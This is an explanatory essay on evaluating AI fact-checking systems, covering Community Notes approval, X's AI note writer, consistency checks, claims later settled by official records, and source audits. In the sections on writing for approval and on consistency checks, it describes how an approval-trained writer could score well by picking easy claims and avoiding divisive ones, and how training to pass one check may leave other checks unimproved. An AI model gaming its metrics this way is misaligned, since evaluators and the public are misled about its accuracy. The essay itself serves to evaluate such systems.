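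Her bot also had trouble finding evidence. State and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, and election officials may explain an incident in a Facebook post that the bot can't necessarily retrieve. It often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already made public. An AI system may therefore rely on fact-checkers even when nobody uses their verdicts to train or grade it.

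The problem is probably widespread. NewsGuard found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms on X, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Some of the unflagged posts may have had no proposed note or too few raters, so the figure doesn't measure the share of corrections that one side blocked.

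### How far approval is evidence of truth

Approval is evidence that a note is accurate only if accurate notes win it more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose that volunteers propose 750 accurate notes and 250 inaccurate ones, and that 20% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones win approval from both sides:

| | Accurate notes | Inaccurate notes | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by both sides | 150 | 5 | 97% |
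| Not approved | 600 | 245 | 71% |

An approved note is very likely to be accurate. But a typical note was already 75% likely to be accurate before anyone rated it, and failing to win approval lowers that chance only slightly. The correction about Pratt's votes, for example, was accurate but failed to win approval. An evaluator should therefore not treat a lack of approval as a sign that an AI system's verdict is wrong.

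The 2% figure matters most, and it probably differs by subject. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, according to a summary by X's Community Notes team. Medical researchers have studied vaccines extensively, so the result may not hold for disputes about crime or the budget. If most people in both parties believed the same myth, a note repeating it could win approval and a note correcting it could fail.

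Jennifer Allen and colleagues compared their fact-checkers with groups of ordinary Americans, balanced by party, who read only each article's headline and opening. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had rated true and one that they had not, the groups' average ratings put the true one higher 90% to 92% of the time when all three fact-checkers had agreed about the articles, and 74% to 78% of the time when they had disagreed. The gap could mean that ordinary people also find the disputed articles harder to judge, or that the fact-checkers' majority verdict was a poor standard. A comparison with fact-checkers can't show which explanation is right.

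An evaluator could estimate how often people approve of errors by mixing some deliberately false verdicts into a survey and telling participants afterwards which ones were false. The survey should use a balanced sample instead of volunteers. It should also report each party's approval separately, because a verdict that both sides find mediocre could get the same overall score as one that only one side accepts.

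### Writing for approval

Approval is weaker evidence when developers train AI systems to win it. X owns the largest AI writer on Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for the platform's owner, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, the AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those rated helpful enough to display.

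X trained one of the writer's two models on what people had found helpful. Other models predict which posts are likely to get a successful note and reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. Once a note has three ratings, another model can delete it if it seems likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, and the writer used only 22% of the ratings. But Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and efficiency, not accuracy. A writer could improve on all three measures by choosing easy claims and avoiding divisive ones.

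The choice of claims matters more when one company runs much of the system. DiResta reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Purnell's earlier description no longer seems to hold. He described the most productive AI writers as the work of small operators, often individuals, although he also wrote that outsiders could not tell who ran them.

X's note writer uses the same public interface as everyone else's, X has published the code, and human raters still decide which notes appear. These limits make it hard for X to get a slanted note past raters who disagree with it. But raters can't control which posts the writer ignores, so an outside evaluator should also check whether it proposes notes equally often on comparable false claims that help each party.

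### Checking whether answers are consistent

If an AI system answers that congressional salaries rose in 2022 and, when the question is reworded, that they did not, we can tell without an answer key that one of the answers is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for systems whose answers humans cannot grade. Their general rule is that the answers to logically related questions must be related in a corresponding way.

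For a claim such as "Members' salaries rose by 21% in 2022", an evaluator could use these checks:

| Change | New question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | "In 2022, the salary of a member of Congress went up by 21%" | The same probability |
| Negate it | "Members' salaries did not rise by 21% in 2022" | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
| Weaken it | "Members' salaries rose in 2022" | At least as high a probability |
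| Repeat it | The same question on another day | The same verdict, unless the evidence has changed |

Splitting a claim into parts gives another check on a system's probabilities. Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 95%, 90% and 40% to the three parts of Senator Klobuchar's claim about psychiatric beds. The probability that all three are true can't be more than 40%, the probability of the least likely part. It also can't be less than 25%, because the chance that at least one part is false is at most the sum of 5%, 10% and 60%, which is 75%.

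Fluri and colleagues tried several of these checks on forecasting questions. GPT-4, now a very old model, violated the negation rule by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of the pairs, and its answers to reworded questions differed by that much 12.5% of the time. By asking the same question four times without rewording it, the researchers found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the large differences.

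When GPT-4 was told to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation errors fell to 2.9%, but large rewording errors rose to 17.3%. Training a system to pass one check may therefore do little to improve its results on the others, so an evaluator should keep some checks secret from the developer.

A stronger system can still make these errors. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, usually evaluated a chess position the same way after researchers rotated or mirrored the board in ways that should not matter, but in rare cases its estimated chance of winning changed enormously. A deliberate search for such positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Someone testing a fact-checking system should likewise search for the wordings most likely to change its verdict, instead of trying a few at random.

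Researchers have since applied similar checks to factual claims. Jakob and colleagues compared milder and harsher wordings of the same claim, and Full Fact asked the same questions every day.

The evaluator must make sure the two versions of a claim are equivalent. "Congress gave itself a 21% raise" and "Members' salaries rose by 21%" look like paraphrases, but a fact-checker who gives partial credit for the larger office budgets could fairly rate the first Mostly False and the second False. Negation is also hard to test on a graded scale, because a claim and its opposite can both be Half True. These checks work best when the AI gives probabilities for specific factual statements.

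Inconsistent answers can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. If a system calls both a claim and its negation true in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. But a consistent system can still make any number of errors. A system that gave every claim a 50% chance of being true would pass the rewording and negation checks, and so would one that always relied on the same incorrect official figure. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a failure to find errors does not mean there are none.

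### Claims that records settle later

Some disputed claims eventually get an answer, when officials certify a vote count, a court makes a finding or an agency releases its files. An evaluator can use them for a test that compares both the AI system and fact-checkers with something closer to ground truth:

1. Collect claims when they first appear, and keep those for which an official record is due by a known date.
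2. Write down which results would make each claim true and which would make it false.
3. Before the record comes out, save the AI system's verdict, probability and sources, and ask fact-checkers to record their own verdicts and probabilities separately. An outside organisation should hold a copy of everything so that nobody can change an answer.
4. When the record arrives, have someone who has not seen the verdicts apply the written rule.
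5. Calculate Brier scores for the system and the fact-checkers, and publish the number of claims that remain unsettled.

This test can reveal whether the system and the fact-checkers make the same mistakes, which panel methods cannot do.

Grok's public replies on X are dated, so an evaluator could compare its verdicts on election results or government statistics with records released afterwards. The evaluator would need to choose the claims by date and subject before looking at Grok's answers, to avoid collecting only striking failures or successes. Deleted replies would still be missing from the sample.

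The written rule matters because official records can change more than once. In August 2024, for example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overstated employment in March of that year by 818,000. Its final revision, published the following February, put the overstatement at about 600,000. A claim about job growth might be true on the original figures and false on the revised ones, so the evaluator has to specify which release counts.

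Court decisions need similar care. An evaluator can use one to settle a claim about what the court decided, but it doesn't always settle what happened. An acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which doesn't establish that the defendant is innocent. A civil court usually needs only to find a claim more likely true than not.

The main weakness of this approach is that it favours claims that can be settled, such as those about vote totals, payments and dates. It doesn't help with what "ending Medicare" means or how many jobs a tax cut created. A system could therefore do very well on these tests and still handle definitions and causal claims badly.

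The claims that get settled may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that politicians make 100 claims, each about a different secret memo, and only 20 of the memos exist. Journalists obtain half of the real memos, which settles 10 true claims. Proving that a memo does not exist is much harder, so investigators manage it for only 4 of the 80 false claims. Among the 14 settled claims, 71% are true. A system that gave every claim a 20% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated on all 100, but its estimates would look far too low on the settled ones.

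Choosing claims that a scheduled record can test largely avoids the bias from selective release, because the record will appear whether or not it supports the claim. Election rumours are good candidates because a certified count can settle many of them within weeks, and DiResta notes that such rumours spread partly because they sometimes turn out to be true. Unscheduled releases are riskier, because a government can publish files that embarrass its opponents and withhold those that embarrass itself.

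Scheduled claims are fewer, so the test takes a long time. If a system is right about 80% of the time, the margin of error is about eight percentage points after 90 settled claims and four or five after 300.

### Auditing the evidence behind a verdict

Auditors can check the sources an AI system cites as soon as it answers, even if no record will ever show whether the claim is true. They look at whether each source exists, supports the sentence that cites it, and concerns the same place and date as the claim.

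Developers have automated some source checking. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a bot that opens the page a note cites and checks that the text supports the note. This check is necessary because language models sometimes invent web addresses. The bot used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether a post needed a note and to check the source, so the same error could occur at both stages. A human auditor, or at least a different model, would be more independent.

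X requires new AI writers to include working links in at least 95% of their notes, but a working link can lead to an irrelevant page. For posts with pictures or video, X's own AI writer applies a stricter check by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a picture is out of context, the source must show exactly the same picture.

Ratings of publishers are easier to collect but less useful. In Li and Bakker's trial, the news sources cited in AI notes scored 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, and those cited in human notes scored 3.21. The ratings covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links, because many of the other links led to social media. Even when the publisher is reputable, the cited page may not support the note.

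Experts may find it easier to agree about sources than about verdicts. In Wilde and colleagues' study, experts agreed far more closely on the type of source an answer cited than on whether claims were true. Deciding whether a page supports a sentence is harder than classifying the page, so experts' agreement on support would probably fall between those two levels. People from opposing parties could do the audit together, since they can agree on what a budget table shows while disagreeing about how to rate the politician who misused it.

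Accurate citations can still support a misleading answer. A system might link to the correct budget table and report that House office allowances rose by 21%, but omit that members' salaries were frozen. An auditor also needs to search for the strongest evidence against the verdict and check whether the system addressed it. This is easier with a record of the system's research. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* provides one, showing daily how a Community Notes bot looks for evidence in fact-checks, government data and news reports.

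The auditor should trace sources to their origin. Three news articles that repeat one official figure are a single piece of evidence, and a system that links to PolitiFact may have copied its verdict. Tracing can show that the whole verdict depends on one figure, though not whether that figure is correct. The auditor can then check the claim again when the figure is revised.
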